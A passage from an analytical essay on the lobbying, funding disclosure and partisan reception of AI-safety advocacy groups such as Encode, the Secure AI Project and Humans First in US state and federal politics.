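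In early January, the two groups hired the same Nebraska law firm within days of each other, and by mid-March they had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in the state. On 15 January, a Republican there introduced a bill that would require chatbot operators to publish safety plans. Republicans in Utah and Tennessee introduced similar bills after the groups registered lobbyists in those states. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to Representative Doug Fiefia's campaign days before he introduced the bill. It also paid for a poll and used the results in a mass texting campaign.

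The timing looks more suspicious than it is, because all three legislatures convene in January and lobbyists normally register before they start work. The $10,000 is harder to explain to a skeptical voter, although donors of all kinds give to legislators who already agree with them. The groups came closest to being a front in Tennessee, where they campaigned under the name Tennesseans for AI Safety from offices in Washington and San Francisco.

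Encode's co-executive director, Adam Billen, replied that his group was nonpartisan and worked "across both parties". The Secure AI Project said it was proud to support legislators from both parties, and that so many officials probably approached it because the public supported AI rules. Neither group had ever called itself conservative, so the Examiner could accuse them of progressive ties but not of faking an identity.

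The Trump administration stopped Utah from requiring these disclosures. In April it was also trying to hold back Nebraska and Tennessee, while Tennessee's bill was still moving through the legislature. The Examiner's report cannot have caused the Utah bill to fail, because the state's legislative session had ended in early March, before the report appeared. The White House opposed state AI laws regardless of who lobbied for them, so a group with conservative donors would have faced the same opposition. Encode and the Secure AI Project still found Republican sponsors in all three states. A better test of their standing will be whether those sponsors work with them again in 2027, now that opponents can quote the article.

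### The same distrust on the left

Progressives are more likely to suspect AI risk groups of serving AI companies. The Spitfire News reporter who covered the Manhattan meeting recalled that critics had called CAIS and similar groups a "smokescreen" for the largest developers, who could gain from rules written around distant catastrophes. The groups disputed this. Humans First's campaign is some evidence against the charge, since the group was asking politicians to refuse money from 11 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

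Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Bernie Sanders, has accused established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development" and contrasted them with people who want to pause it, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. Recent Democratic primaries have probably reinforced this view. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that in North Carolina, Brad Carson's network backed Valerie Foushee against Nida Allam, whom Sanders had endorsed. Foushee won narrowly. In California, Scott Wiener ran against Saikat Chakrabarti, a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A progressive who supported Allam or Chakrabarti could easily conclude that AI safety money goes to the party's establishment.

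Critics of Horizon's fellowship similarly feared that talk of catastrophe would draw attention away from bias and privacy. Spitfire News also worried about who would enforce new laws. The Trump administration would have enforced any federal law that Humans First helped to pass in 2026, and governors like DeSantis would enforce some state laws. For example, a rule to keep children off chatbots could require every adult to show identification. A Democratic office may therefore refuse to join a bipartisan coalition even if it agrees with everything the coalition says about the technology.

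Moskovitz's money can make conservatives suspicious because he is a major Democratic donor, and progressives suspicious because he was an early investor in Anthropic. A group that reassures Republicans by pointing out that technology executives support its bill may confirm progressives' suspicions.

### Tolerated but unused

An organization may be the last to notice that its own side merely tolerates it, because nobody writes an exposé about that. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced an AI bill together, but only Sanders spoke at length about existential risk. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" to describe immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. An AI risk adviser might count her speech as a success because it included the adviser's vocabulary. Transformer raised the question of whether left-wing populists would keep any interest in safety once Sanders passed the leadership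 to Ocasio-Cortez.

Humans First has a similar problem with its own protesters. None of those who spoke to Transformer in Kenilworth seemed to know much about the group beyond its name. They wanted to stop a data center, and Humans First had given them a date and some publicity. If Kremer asked them next year to support a bill on biological weapons, they might not do it.

For years, a think tank might let its AI specialist publish whatever she likes and include her in a panel each spring, but never send her to brief a committee. The Foundation for American Innovation had a setback of this kind with the administration, which took up testing and then weakened the office responsible for it. A funder can detect this problem by asking whether anyone called the specialist in the week before a decision, while the party was still making up its mind. If nobody did, her invitations to speak are weak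 evidence of influence.

A more acceptable messenger may help a group that officials see as being on the other side, but will not help a group that its own party ignores, because that party already accepts the group's people and has found no use for their work. Such a group may need to offer something more practical, such as draft text or a quick answer before a hearing, or take its work to a committee or agency that has to make the decision.

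### Whether early disclosure helps

Humans First disclosed its link to CAIS when reporters asked, but Schachtel's article was already out. His strongest point was that the group's website didn't name its founders. If the site had named them in January, he would have had no secret to reveal, though he could still have attacked their politics.

Fox News and Townhall presented the incorporation records as a discovery in July, although The Dossier had named the incorporators and Ornstein had spoken to NBC News in March. Humans First helped prolong the coverage by leaving obvious questions unanswered. It did not tell Transformer whether it had other funders, and Kremer kept the size of the loan private.

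The two groups in the Examiner's article offer a rough comparison. Revanur had named Encode's main funder years earlier, and the Examiner used her own words as evidence of ties to the left. The Secure AI Project kept its donors private, so the Examiner reported where its leaders used to work. Both groups drew scrutiny, even though only Encode had named its main funder. But the headline called their connections "links", while Fox and Townhall called Humans First's network "hidden". Encode's honesty about its funder may explain some of that difference, but Humans First had also started calling itself conservative, which may explain some of it too.

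Early disclosure therefore probably reduces the damage from being accused of running a front group, but it doesn't prevent the accusation. It will not persuade Sacks, who objects to the policies as well as the money. It also cannot remove the suspicion that a sponsor has bought an endorsement, or change where the money came from. Right on Crime could at least point to a conservative first donor, while Humans First's first known money came from CAIS.

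Disclosure helps an organization's allies more than its opponents. Toscano put his institute's name beside Kremer's, and a Republican legislator who works with her needs to be able to tell colleagues who started the group. Before its first event, a new organization should publish who incorporated it, the amount and terms of any loan, who can replace its leader, and whether it has a sister organization in the other party. Some conservatives would then refuse to join, but that is better than losing them after they have signed a public letter.
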